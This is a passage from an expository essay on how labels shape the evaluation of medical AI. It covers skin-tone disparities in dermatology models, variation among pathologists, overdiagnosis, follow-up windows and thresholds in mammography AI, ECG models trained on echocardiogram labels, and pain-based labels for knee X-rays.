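Expert labels can also be less accurate for some patients than for others. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) describes a test set of 656 photographs of lesions that Stanford clinics biopsied between 2010 and 2020. The researchers grouped patients by Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-step scale from very light (I) to very dark (VI). The two lightest types contributed 208 images and the two darkest 207, and the researchers matched these groups as closely as they could on diagnosis, age, sex and date. The clinics take a photograph of every lesion they biopsy, from about six inches away, so benign and malignant lesions were photographed in the same way.

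Daneshjou and colleagues tested three models. ModelDerm was available online, DeepDerm followed the method and data sources of Esteva and colleagues, and the third had learned from HAM10000. Their AUROCs, where 0.5 is what guessing would achieve, fell sharply from the values on their original test data:

| Model | Original test data | All Stanford images | Types I–II | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
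| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Skin tone accounts for only part of the fall. The Stanford set includes uncommon diseases, and its benign lesions had all looked worrying enough to biopsy. Without the uncommon diseases, the three models improved to 0.74, 0.64 and 0.71, still far below their original results. With the cut-offs from the original data, DeepDerm detected 69% of the malignant lesions on the lightest skin and 23% on the darkest.

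Three dermatologists judged the same photographs without knowing the pathology. By majority vote, they identified 72% of malignant lesions on the lightest skin and 59% on the darkest. Each group had fewer than 50 malignant lesions, so this difference amounts to about six cancers. For common diseases alone, the gap was wider, at 93% and 62%. The dermatologists had only photographs, and Daneshjou and colleagues make no claim about how well they would do in a clinic. But many training sets get their labels the same way, from dermatologists judging photographs. A model trained on such labels would learn to miss more cancers on dark skin, and many of those misses would be scored as correct on a test set labelled the same way.

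Biopsy labels alone don't make a model accurate on dark skin. Every cancer in the HAM10000 model's training data had a tissue diagnosis, which Daneshjou and colleagues suggest is one reason it had the highest AUROC of the three models. It still did little better than guessing on the darkest skin, because its training images came mostly from white patients. When the researchers fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on the Stanford images, its AUROC rose to 0.74 for the lightest skin types and 0.77 for the darkest. DeepDerm's rose to 0.72 and 0.74. On the darkest skin, both fine-tuned models did better than the dermatologists. These results need confirmation elsewhere, because they come from a small number of cancers at one institution, and the models had also learned that institution's style of photography during fine-tuning.

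Later work suggests that the differences persist. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, found that AUROC was on average 0.07 lower on darker skin. It also found that accuracy was highest in specialist clinics and lowest with smartphone images, so a result from a dermatology department is weak evidence of how well an app will work at home. ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose model, showed a similar weakness. According to *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, Patel Housley and colleagues tested it in 2025 on 324 images with biopsy results and found it significantly less accurate for melanoma on skin types III to VI than on lighter skin. Many studies don't allow such a comparison because dermoscopy research rarely reports sensitivity and specificity by skin type, according to the review *Dermoscopy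 at an Inflection Point*.

### How far a biopsy escapes expert opinion

A biopsy diagnosis is still one pathologist's visual judgement. In *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) measured how much that judgement varies for melanocytic lesions, which are growths of pigment cells, from moles to melanomas. The project began after Elmore's own skin biopsy received three independent interpretations, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma.

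In the study, 187 pathologists from ten US states each examined 48 of 240 biopsies on glass slides, and 36 to 39 pathologists saw each slide. The pathologists used an average of ten different diagnostic terms per case, which the researchers sorted into five classes by recommended treatment. At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists examined the same slides again without being told they had seen them before. Three experienced skin pathologists had set the reference diagnosis for each case by studying it independently and then reaching a consensus.

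| Class | Typical diagnosis | Same pathologist gave the same class again | Pathologists matched the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | 77% | 92% |
| II | Moderately abnormal mole | 35% | 25% |
| III | Severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | 60% | 40% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | 63% | 43% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | 83% | 72% |

The 240 biopsies included a much higher share of difficult cases than a pathologist normally sees. Elmore and colleagues adjusted for this and estimated that the panel would confirm 82.8% of diagnoses in ordinary practice. Most of that agreement comes from class I, which accounts for about 83% of biopsied pigmented lesions. Their figures imply that pathologists would match the panel on only about 37% of the other lesions.

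A dataset that needs only "benign" or "malignant" labels avoids some of these disagreements, since a thin melanoma and a thicker one get the same label. But class III contains both severely abnormal moles, which are benign, and melanoma in situ, which is malignant but has not yet grown beyond the top layer of the skin. Pathologists matched the panel on only 40% of class III cases. They may do better in practice, since the study gave them a single slide per case and no chance to consult a colleague. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* notes that label errors in cancer datasets tend to affect certain diagnoses more than others.

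A biopsy diagnosis can therefore be an outcome-based label for a model that reads photographs, because it adds information from outside the photograph. For a model that reads scanned biopsy slides, the same diagnosis is an expert label, and the expert ceiling applies again, because the model receives images of the same tissue that the pathologist saw. Wu, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Scale-Aware Transformers for Diagnosing Melanocytic Lesions*, trained such a model on scans of the 240 biopsies, with the three-person consensus as the label. They used 102 scans for training, 23 for validation and 115 for testing, and merged the two lowest-risk classes because those classes had few examples.

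The model was about as accurate as the 187 pathologists. Because the consensus of three experts defined the correct diagnosis, the model agreed with those experts about as often as practising pathologists did. The experts also marked the region of each slide that best supported their diagnosis, and Wu and colleagues used these marks to prepare the training labels. The experts therefore determined both the diagnoses that the model learned and which tissue counted as evidence for them.

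### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Even if pathologists always agreed, their diagnoses would be limited as labels, because a pathologist sees tissue from a single moment and has to infer from its appearance how the tumour would have behaved. In *The New England Journal of Medicine* in December 2019, the physicians Adewole Adamson and H. Gilbert Welch argued that pathology can't supply the label that matters most. Healthcare IT News quotes their view that doctors are interested in "a dynamic process", a tumour destined to cause symptoms. Some abnormalities meet the pathological definition of cancer but would never have caused symptoms or death. Correctly detecting one of these is called overdiagnosis.

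A model trained on pathology labels can't learn to separate harmful from harmless cancers, because the labels don't distinguish them. Suppose pathologists diagnose 100 melanomas, of which 70 would eventually have caused harm. One model finds all 70 of these and 10 of the harmless ones. Another finds 50 of the harmful ones and all 30 harmless ones. Both have a sensitivity of 80% against pathology, although the first is far more useful to patients. (The figure of 70 is invented, and nobody can count the harmless melanomas directly.)

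Adamson and Welch also expected AI to increase the number of such diagnoses. Software reads slides faster and more cheaply than a pathologist, which may encourage doctors to take more biopsies, and Health Imaging quotes their warning that higher throughput "will only increase opportunities for overdiagnosis". This prediction depends on how doctors behave, and it could be wrong if a more specific model leads them to biopsy fewer moles. The argument about labels doesn't depend on the prediction. Becker's Hospital Review's *Physician viewpoint* quotes them as saying that machine learning can't solve the gold-standard problem but could expose it further.

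Welch suggests, in Cancerworld's report, that a diverse panel of pathologists examine each slide and that the label reflect how far they agree. Elmore and colleagues' data would allow this, because dozens of pathologists judged every slide. If 20 of 40 pathologists call a lesion melanoma, the label could be 0.5, and a model trained on such labels would give borderline lesions an intermediate score. A doctor might then choose a smaller operation or closer monitoring. Graded labels are expensive, and they measure uncertainty about the diagnosis, not danger to the patient, since all 40 pathologists could correctly recognise a melanoma that would never have spread.

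Follow-up shows how a lesion behaves, which is closer to what patients need to know than a biopsy result. Some moles in HAM10000 were labelled this way, after staying unchanged for a year and a half. The same method rarely works for melanomas, because doctors remove them as soon as they find them. If the patient stays well, the operation may have saved their life or been unnecessary, and the record looks the same either way. Researchers can still train a model on deaths and recurrences after treatment, as some have done for prostate cancer, but it will then predict how treated patients fare.

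Elmore and colleagues recommend molecular tests to support pathologists' visual judgement. Daneshjou and colleagues relied on one for a borderline growth, which they labelled malignant because a stain showed widespread loss of the protein p16. Such a test can make labels more consistent, since it depends less on how a lesion looks to one person. Whether it also separates harmful from harmless cancers depends on how its developers validated it. A marker chosen because it agreed with pathologists' diagnoses will reproduce their definition of cancer, which includes cancers that would never have caused harm.

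## Later cancer diagnoses as labels for mammograms

Few women who attend breast screening have a biopsy. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study of 461,818 women, radiologists recalled 41.9 of every 1,000 for further tests, doctors took tissue from 10.4, and 6.2 turned out to have cancer. Biopsies alone would label about 1% of the mammograms, mostly from women whose scans already looked suspicious. Labels for the other 99% have to come from whether the women are later diagnosed with cancer.

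Screening programmes are well placed to supply later diagnoses. They invite the same women every one to three years, which gives radiologists another chance to find a cancer missed at an earlier screening. Cancer registries record many of the tumours diagnosed between appointments. Sweden's breast cancer register covers the whole country, as Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) note in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, so it includes women who have moved to another region. An overlooked breast cancer also stays untreated until someone diagnoses it, so treatment does not hide its development, as removal does for a melanoma.

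### Two tests of Google's mammography model

Early studies of AI for mammography seldom followed women for more than 12 months. Researchers at Google and DeepMind followed them for longer (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020, *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*). They added three months to the local screening interval to allow for late appointments, which gave 39 months in the UK, where women attend every three years, and 27 months in the US. They labelled a mammogram positive if a biopsy confirmed cancer within that period, and negative if the woman had a later screen without cancer. They excluded women with neither outcome.

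The UK test set was a random sample of 25,856 women from two centres, 414 of whom had cancer. The model's specificity was 1.2 percentage points higher than that of the first radiologist to read each mammogram, and its sensitivity was 2.7 points higher. The confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity ran from 3 points worse to 8.5 points better, so the study showed only that the model was not much worse at finding cancers. The model was also no more than five points worse than the second reader or the final decision after any disagreement.

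The model's lead was larger in the US, at 5.7 percentage points for specificity and 9.4 for sensitivity. Those figures come from a single academic hospital, and the sample had far more cancers than ordinary screening would produce. Six other American radiologists then read 500 of the US mammograms, and the model's AUROC was 0.115 above their average. Not all six had specialist training in breast imaging, which may have made them easier to beat. But they could often consult a woman's history and earlier mammograms, while the model received only the latest images.

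A larger British study tested a newer version of the model (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). It covered 115,973 women from five National Health Service screening services, again with a 39-month window. The model flagged 54.1% of the 2,001 women with cancer, and the first reader flagged 43.7%. Specificity was 94.3% for the model and 95.2% for the reader, well within the five-point margin the researchers had set in advance. The model therefore flagged about 208 more cancers than the reader and raised roughly 1,000 more false alarms, or about five for each additional cancer.

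Many of those false alarms would take up staff time without bringing a woman back to hospital, because British services use a further review to settle disagreements between readers. When Kelly and colleagues simulated using the model as the second reader, these reviews increased by 60%, but total reading time fell by 32%. The simulated pairing found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that they had found. Of the 231, 215 were invasive or high-grade, which makes overdiagnosis less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

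The labels needed some correction first. Local databases had missed some interval cancers, so the researchers added known cases at random until each service's interval cancer rate matched the officially reported one. Some women had no follow-up screen even though they were young enough to be invited again, and the researchers replaced them with women who had one. This made the negative labels more reliable, although Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that it may have removed women who find it hard to attend regularly.

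### What a sensitivity of 54% is made of

A model that misses almost half of all cancers sounds poor. But radiologists had found only 876 of the 2,001 cancers at the screening visit itself. Another 336 were interval cancers, and 789 came to light at the next screen, about three years later. The model's results differed sharply between the first group and the other two:

| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Flagged by the model | Sensitivity |
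|---|---|---|---|
| At the same screening visit | 876 | 800 | 91.3% |
| Between screens | 336 | 84 | 25.0% |
| At the next screen | 789 | 198 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | 1,082 | 54.1% |

A study that counted only the first group would report a sensitivity of 91.3%. Adding the interval cancers would lower it to 72.9%, and adding the next-round cancers would lower it to 54.1%, with no change in the model or its threshold. Published studies differ in which cancers they count. Of the six studies that report accuracy in the systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, two counted only screen-detected cancers, and four added interval cancers over 12 or 24 months.

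The definition can also change whether the model or the radiologist appears better. Suppose 100 women in a screening round have a visible cancer. One radiologist and one model each find 70 of the cancers, and their misses are unrelated. Only the radiologist can recall women, so the 70 cancers the radiologist finds are biopsied and count as screen-detected. The model flags 49 of those 70 and 21 of the 30 that surface later.

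The radiologist finds all 70 screen-detected cancers and none of the 30 later ones, while the model finds 70% of each group. Both therefore find 70 of the 100 cancers, but their equal performance is visible only in the full set. If follow-up ends before the 30 later cancers are diagnosed, the 21 that the model found early count as false alarms.

Danish screening data come close to this invented case. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a model and the first reader flagged exactly the same number of cancers at one of the thresholds tested, but they flagged different ones:

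| Cancers | First reader | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,479 screen-detected | 1,262 (85.3%) | 1,162 (78.6%) |
| 562 interval | 39 (6.9%) | 139 (24.7%) |
| All 2,041 | 1,301 (63.7%) | 1,301 (63.7%) |

The human readers' combined decision scored 100% on the screen-detected cancers because those cancers were found through the readers' own recalls. *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* shows the same pattern in UK data. The first reader flagged 90.8% of screen-detected cancers and 7.2% of interval cancers, while the AI system flagged 85.9% and 31.7%, respectively. Across both groups, the reader flagged 1,581 of 2,011 cancers and the AI system flagged 1,568.

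Because radiologists' decisions lead to biopsies, a group of women with benign biopsies over-represents the radiologists' own false alarms. This makes radiologists look worse in comparisons with AI, as it did in Shen and colleagues' ultrasound study. *Effect of Benign Biopsy Findings on an Artificial Intelligence–Based Cancer Detector* (Zouzos, Milovanovic and colleagues, 2023) examined 135 Swedish women who had a benign biopsy after screening. Radiologists had recalled 57% of them, while a commercial AI system would have flagged only 15%. The paper suggests studying whether AI could prevent unnecessary biopsies. Among all 7,583 women without cancer, however, the system flagged 290 and the radiologists recalled 154.

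### How the follow-up window changes the winner

Schurz and colleagues directly measured the effect of the follow-up window. They used VAI.B, a Swedish platform for testing AI systems on screening mammograms from three regions, to compare three commercial systems with the original decisions of pairs of radiologists. The radiologists' sensitivity was 93% with a 12-month window, 73% with 24 months, 54% with 36 months and 33% with 48 months. Their decisions were the same, but each longer window added cancers in women whom they had mostly not recalled. All three AI systems did worse than the radiologists at 12 and 24 months and matched them at 36 months.

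Part of the radiologists' decline comes from how the labels are defined. Swedish women attend screening about every two years, so with a 36-month window, a cancer the radiologists found in 2018 can also count as one they missed in 2016.

Schurz and colleagues conclude that 36 months is the shortest window that does not favour radiologists. Their result can't establish this, because a tie between the AI systems and the radiologists shows that the window is fair only if the two are equally good. If the systems were worse, a window that produced a tie would favour them. McKinney and colleagues' rule is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on which performs better. It makes the window just long enough to include the next screen, when radiologists examine the breast again. In Sweden, that would be about 27 months. Even then, a mammogram is labelled healthy if radiologists miss the cancer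 at both screens.

Schurz and colleagues also think that short follow-up windows probably explain why an earlier systematic review found 94% of AI systems less accurate than radiologists. This is plausible, but they did not rescore those systems with longer follow-up. The window seems to matter less in some comparisons. In McKinney and colleagues' study with six radiologists, the model's lead was similar with one year of follow-up and with 27 months. Those six had not made the original recall decisions, so short follow-up gave them less of an advantage. They may still have had some advantage, because radiologists with similar training tend to suspect the same lesions.

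### Thresholds set on old mammograms

Waiting for outcomes means working with old images, because it takes years to confirm that a woman was healthy. A pathologist can confirm a cancer within days, so a carelessly assembled dataset can combine recent mammograms of women with cancer and older ones of healthy women, taken on different machines.

Schurz and colleagues deliberately created such a mismatch. They set each AI system's threshold using cancers from later years and healthy mammograms from earlier ones, so that the system detected as many cancers as the radiologists did. When they applied these thresholds to a representative set, the systems detected 17% to 19% more cancers than intended, but false alarms rose by 87% to 130%. The opposite mismatch, with early cancers and late healthy mammograms, had much smaller effects. It changed detection by −3% to +1% and false alarms by −13% to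 +6%.

The make of the mammography machine mattered even more. Thresholds set on images from GE machines and applied to images from Philips machines increased detection by 11% to 33% and false alarms by 63% to 442%. When Schurz and colleagues applied Philips thresholds to GE images, false alarms fell, but detection also fell by 13% to 33%. A hospital that changed its equipment without resetting the threshold could miss many cancers, and it might not notice for years if it relied on follow-up to find the problem.

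Kelly and colleagues encountered this problem in live use. Between November 2023 and February 2024, they ran the Google model on mammograms from 9,266 women at 12 London screening sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had chosen its thresholds using much older images. In the first weeks, the model flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%.

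The researchers reset the thresholds, but follow-up had barely begun, so they could not use outcomes to choose the new ones. They aimed instead for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The model's recall rate fell to 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other, while the first readers' rate was 4.7% at both, so only one service met the target. Limiting the recall rate limits the workload, but it doesn't show whether the model is flagging the women who have cancer.

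Newer equipment was one likely cause. In the earlier part of the study, the model had flagged 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those from an older one. The first readers' specificity had also risen since 2016. The model still ranked women well, with a per-breast AUROC of 0.98 for cancers found at the screening visit, so the problem was mainly the choice of threshold.

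### Interval cancers that look normal in hindsight

A long window helps a detection model learn only if the earlier mammogram contains a trace of the cancer. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) studied 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme. Three experienced radiologists reviewed the last screening mammogram before each diagnosis, mixed with 90 normal ones, without knowing where the cancers had appeared. They jointly judged that 37 of the 119 mammograms taken before a cancer diagnosis showed an abnormality that called for more tests, and that the other 82 did not.

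The researchers also ran a commercial AI system, ProFound AI, which rates from 0 to 100 its confidence that a mammogram contains cancer. It gave a score of at least 50 to 19 of the 37 cancers that the radiologists could see in hindsight (51.4%), and to 11 of the 82 that they could not (13.4%). Subelack and colleagues conclude from the 11 high scores that the system can identify some cancers that are invisible to people. But according to the reference figures they use, 13.4% of cancer-free women also score at least 50, so we would expect 11 high scores even if the system could detect nothing in these 82 mammograms.

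ProFound AI's second output, a forecast of cancer risk over the next two years, did slightly better. It placed 12 of the 82 women in its highest category, compared with about seven expected from the 9% rate in a general Swedish screening population. The difference is too small to rely on. Subelack and colleagues also didn't know where the tumours were, so they couldn't check whether the system had marked the right place in any of the mammograms.

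The study also relied on expert judgment to decide which cancers counted as invisible. For 42 of the 82 mammograms, at least one of the three radiologists gave a rating high enough to call for a group discussion under the study's rules. Some of these ratings may have reflected a faint trace of cancer that a reader noticed and the group dismissed. Others may have been false alarms in women who happened to be diagnosed with cancer later.

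Repeated screens of the same women offer better evidence that early traces exist. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI Mammography Platform Shows Promising Results for Detecting Subclinical Breast Cancer* describes a study of more than 116,000 women over three screening rounds, two years apart. In women who later had cancer, the average AI score of the affected breast was twice that of the other breast in the first round and 16 times as high in the third. Age and family history can't explain a difference between two breasts of the same woman. But a few very high scores could have produced the first-round difference, so the averages don't show how many of the cancers were detectable early.

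### Tumours that may not have existed yet

McKinney and colleagues concede that a long follow-up window may also include tumours that did not yet exist at the time of the mammogram. Such labels train a detection model to look for tumours that aren't in the image. Nobody knows how many such tumours are included, so a sensitivity of 54% can't be judged against a perfect score of 100%.

The objection is weaker against a comparison between a model and a radiologist, because cancers that left no trace lower both scores. Either reader can flag women with such cancers only by luck or because something else about the breast looked suspicious. In Kelly and colleagues' data, the model flagged 5.7% of the women without cancer, and the first reader flagged 4.8%. At those rates, if none of the 1,125 later cancers had left any sign in the images, the model would have flagged about 64 of them and the first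 reader about 54. The model actually flagged 282.

The positions of the model's marks support the same conclusion. Among the interval cancers it flagged, the model picked the correct breast in 88.0% and the exact lesion in 58.1%. For cancers found at the next screen, the figures were 85.7% and 53.1%. Kelly and colleagues had lesion positions for only two of the five services. If the proportions hold for the rest, the model marked the right spot in about one in seven of all later cancers. For most of the others, we can't tell from the data whether the tumour was absent or the model failed to detect it.

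Marking the right spot does not guarantee an earlier diagnosis either. In the Swiss programme, doctors had ordered further tests, including some biopsies, for 15 of the 37 women whose cancers were visible in hindsight, and had found no cancer at the time. A retrospective study would count those 15 cancers as detected if a model had flagged them, although the tests might have come back clear again. Trials in which doctors act on a model's advice can measure the benefit directly. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI-supported screening reduced interval cancers by 12%, according to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

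### Models that predict future cancers

Developers can also avoid the problem by training a model to estimate the risk of a later cancer. The labels still come from the date of diagnosis, usually as the yearly yes-or-no answers described earlier, but a positive label is correct even if no tumour existed when the woman had her mammogram. The model can learn from early signs of a tumour and from anything else in the image that makes a later cancer more likely, such as dense tissue. A high score is therefore a reason to watch a woman more closely, though there may be nothing for a doctor to biopsy.

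Mirai is one of the most widely tested models of this kind. It estimates risk from a single mammography examination, and AuntMinnieEurope's *Mirai shows promise for detecting interval breast cancers* reports that researchers have validated it on about 2 million mammograms from 21 countries. Several newer models also use a woman's earlier mammograms, which lets them learn from changes over time. Examples from 2026 appear in *Longitudinal Multi-View Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* and in the work of Thrun and colleagues.

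A recent British study ran Mirai on mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal between 2014 and 2016, and tested how well it predicted interval cancers. One measure was the C-index, the probability that, of two women, the one diagnosed sooner has the higher score. HealthDay's *Risk Scores Generated by AI Algorithm Can ID Interval Breast Cancers* gives values of 0.67 to 0.71 across four age groups and 0.67 to 0.70 across four levels of breast density, where guessing would give 0.5. Neither age nor density alone explains Mirai's predictions, because it ranked women within each group better than chance. It may be partly detecting tumours that radiologists overlooked, and partly recognising healthy tissue that is more likely to become cancerous.

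The predictions are useful for groups but weak for individuals. The 20% of women with the highest scores had 42.4% of the interval cancers, about twice what a random fifth would have, and the top 1% had 3.6%. In Kelly and colleagues' data, about 29 of every 10,000 women had an interval cancer. At that rate, giving an extra scan to the 2,000 highest-scoring women in a group of 10,000 would reach about 12 of the 29. More than 1,980 of the scans would go to women who would not develop an interval cancer, and the scans could help the other 12 only if their tumours were already visible. The ScreenTrustMRI trial has tested a similar approach with MRI.

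*DL Risk Scores Flag Interval Cancers in Breast Screening* explains that the British study excluded cancers found at the next screen. This keeps the comparison between interval cancers and healthy women clean, but among the women Kelly and colleagues studied, cancers found at the next screen outnumbered interval cancers by more than two to one. A service that used Mirai to choose women for extra scans could not exclude women with these cancers in advance. Some of them would probably score high, and an extra scan might find their cancers years earlier. The 42.4% figure leaves out this possible benefit.

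## Labels from another test or from the patient

The labels for mammograms still depend partly on which women radiologists send for a biopsy. Developers can reduce that dependence by taking the input from a cheap test and the label from a source that measures the condition more directly, such as a more expensive scan or the patient's own report of pain. Nobody has to interpret the cheap test to produce the label, so a model can learn to use details in it that no expert knows how to read.

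### Pairing an electrocardiogram with an echocardiogram

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, usually for ten seconds and from 12 angles. It is cheap, and doctors mostly use it to look for abnormal rhythms and heart attacks. An echocardiogram is an ultrasound scan of the heart's chambers and valves. It can reveal structural heart disease, such as a leaking valve, a thickened wall or a low ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat). Many hospital patients have both tests, so a hospital's archive already contains ECGs paired with echocardiogram results that can serve as their labels.

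*EchoNext* (Elias and Finer, 2026) describes a public dataset of 100,000 ECGs from adults at Columbia University's medical centre who had an ECG and an echocardiogram within a year of each other between 2008 and 2022. The developers recorded eleven findings from the echocardiogram reports as yes or no, with the cut-off at moderate disease. For example, an ejection fraction of 45% or less counts as a yes, as does a heart wall at least 13 mm thick. A patient with any of the eleven findings is labelled as having structural heart disease.

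An ECG is labeled positive if it was taken in the year before an echocardiogram that showed disease. If none of the patient's echocardiograms showed disease, every ECG taken before the latest echocardiogram is labeled negative, however old it is. Suppose a man had ECGs in March 2018 and June 2019 and an echocardiogram in January 2020. If the echocardiogram showed a weak heart, the 2019 ECG is positive and the 2018 ECG fits neither rule. If the echocardiogram was normal, both ECGs are negative. Treating the two cases differently makes sense for conditions that develop and persist, because a heart that is healthy now was probably healthy two years ago, but a diseased heart may have been healthy then too. It makes less sense for fluid around the heart, which can disappear.

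Other teams allow a shorter gap between tests. *Ensemble Deep Learning Algorithm for Structural Heart Disease Screening Using Electrocardiographic Images* (2025) used 30 days, and Hughes, Somani and colleagues (2024), in *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction*, used two weeks. The length of the gap may matter less than it does for mammograms. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, paired the tests of 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital and allowed up to a year between them, but the median gap was two days. The tested model's AUROC was about 0.79 whether they allowed 30 days or 365.

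That model, EchoNext-Mini, was trained on the Columbia dataset. Its inputs are the ECG trace, the patient's age and sex, and five standard ECG measurements. It outputs twelve probabilities, one for each of the eleven findings and one for any structural heart disease.

The labels still involve some human judgement, because cardiologists interpret echocardiograms and their measurements vary. The developers also treated a blank field in an echocardiogram report as "no disease". They checked 50 patient charts per label and found at most one error for each label. However, staff at Columbia almost always filled in the fields, while in Boston only 11.5% of reports graded aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Otabor and colleagues worked out most of the missing grades from other measurements and found that 278 of 40,606 assumed negatives (0.68%) had the condition.

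Blank fields can also make a model look better than it is. The AUROC for detecting a leaking aortic valve was 0.730 when blanks were counted as healthy and 0.634 among patients whose reports had a grade. Staff grade a valve more often when they suspect a problem, so patients with blank fields tend to be easy negatives. Otabor and colleagues treat the two figures as upper and lower bounds on the model's true performance.

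### From low ejection fraction to EchoNext

In 2019, Attia and colleagues published a model that detected a low ejection fraction from an ECG with an AUROC of 0.93. Hughes and colleagues later reached 0.94 with a similar network. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools for the Screening of Structural and Valvular Heart Disease* describes a broader model from 2022, rECHOmmend, trained on over two million ECGs to predict several kinds of structural disease within a year. At a sensitivity of 90%, 42% of the patients it flagged had disease.

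Some apparent false alarms may be early detections, as some are with mammograms. Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* that AI models that read electrocardiograms can identify people who have a normal echocardiogram now but a higher risk of a weak heart later.

EchoNext, the full-sized model behind EchoNext-Mini, was described in *Nature* in July 2025 and was trained on data from 230,000 patients. NewYork-Presbyterian, the hospital system that developed it with Columbia, compared it with 13 cardiologists across 3,200 ECG reviews. The cardiologists had the model's help in half of the reviews. The model scored 77%, while the cardiologists scored 64% on their own and 69% with help. Since they still scored lower than the model when they saw its output, they presumably overruled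 it in some cases where it was right.

Accounts of the study differ on what these percentages measure. The hospital presents 77% as the share of structural heart problems that the model found, while JUCM, an urgent care journal, gives 77.3% as the model's accuracy, which also counts healthy hearts correctly cleared. The difference matters because a model or a cardiologist can find more disease by flagging more people. The cardiologists were also at a disadvantage because they had no medical history or physical examination to go on, as ICNS points out, and the task was unfamiliar. Pierre Elias, who led the project, says that medical schools teach that an ECG can't reveal structural heart disease. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that EchoNext would outperform a cardiologist in a clinic, but stronger evidence that the ECG contains information cardiologists don't use and that their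 readings would have made poor training labels.

The developers also ran EchoNext silently for eight months on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram. It flagged 9% of them, and 55% of those flagged had their first echocardiogram within the next year. Nearly three-quarters of those scans showed structural disease, twice the usual rate for a first scan. The doctors ordering the scans did not know the model's predictions, so the predictions can't have influenced who had one. The other 45% of flagged patients have no label, and their rate of disease could be lower than that of the patients who were scanned.

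In 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared EchoNext to detect six types of structural heart disease, according to NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection*. The SAGE trial is testing whether the model improves detection and care in emergency departments. One patient in the trial was a 45-year-old man whom doctors had treated for asthma and sent home. The model flagged his ECG, an echocardiogram showed advanced heart muscle disease, and six months later he had a heart transplant. A single case can't show how often this happens, and NewYork-Presbyterian has a financial interest in EchoNext because it helped fund the company Elias founded to develop it further.

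Otabor and colleagues ran an independent test, but only of the smaller model, EchoNext-Mini. Its AUROC for any structural disease was 0.820 on Columbia's own test set and 0.790 in Boston. In Boston it was best at detecting a weak right ventricle (0.837) and worst at detecting thickened heart walls (0.679). Its probabilities for individual findings were far too high at both hospitals. In Boston, for example, the average predicted probability of fluid around the heart was 39%, but only 0.6% of patients had it.

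This fault is easy to correct because it barely affects how the model ranks patients. The outputs behave as if every finding were as common as its absence. If p is the share of training ECGs with the finding, the correction is:

log-odds(corrected) = log-odds(raw) + log(p / (1 − p))

For a finding present in 5% of training ECGs, the correction changes a raw output of 40% to about 3.4%. It requires no new echocardiograms, so a hospital without its own labels can apply it.

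Randomised trials have begun to test whether such predictions change what doctors find. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a systematic review, includes one with 22,641 patients from Mayo Clinic practices. The review concludes that ECG algorithms helped doctors detect more heart conditions, including low ejection fraction, but that improvements in outcomes such as mortality were sometimes modest.

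### Knee X-rays labelled by the patient's pain

No scan is a better source of information about pain than the patient. Emma Pierson, David Cutler and colleagues used patients' reports of pain in a 2021 *Nature Medicine* study of knee osteoarthritis, the breakdown of cartilage in the joint. Black patients report more severe knee pain than white patients even when radiologists judge their X-rays to be similar. Tradeoffs' *This Algorithm Can Help Docs Better ID Pain in Black Patients* (2021) explains that people sometimes attribute such differences to stress or socioeconomic conditions instead of worse disease.

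The comparison depends on how radiologists measure the disease, which is usually with a Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a five-step score for visible damage. Stanford HAI, a university institute, quotes one of the study's authors, Jure Leskovec of Stanford, as saying that researchers developed the scale in the 1950s with "a not very diverse population". The scale may omit some kinds of painful damage, in which case labels based on it would too.

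Pierson and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the pain score the patient reported for each knee. Tu Salud reports a full sample of 36,369 X-rays from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Almost 20% of the patients were Black, and many had low incomes or little education. The training set contained 25,049 of the images, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Deep Learning Approach May Reduce Knee Pain Disparities*.

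The main result concerns the share of the racial gap in pain that each measure of severity explains:

share explained = 1 − (gap between patients with equal severity ÷ overall gap)

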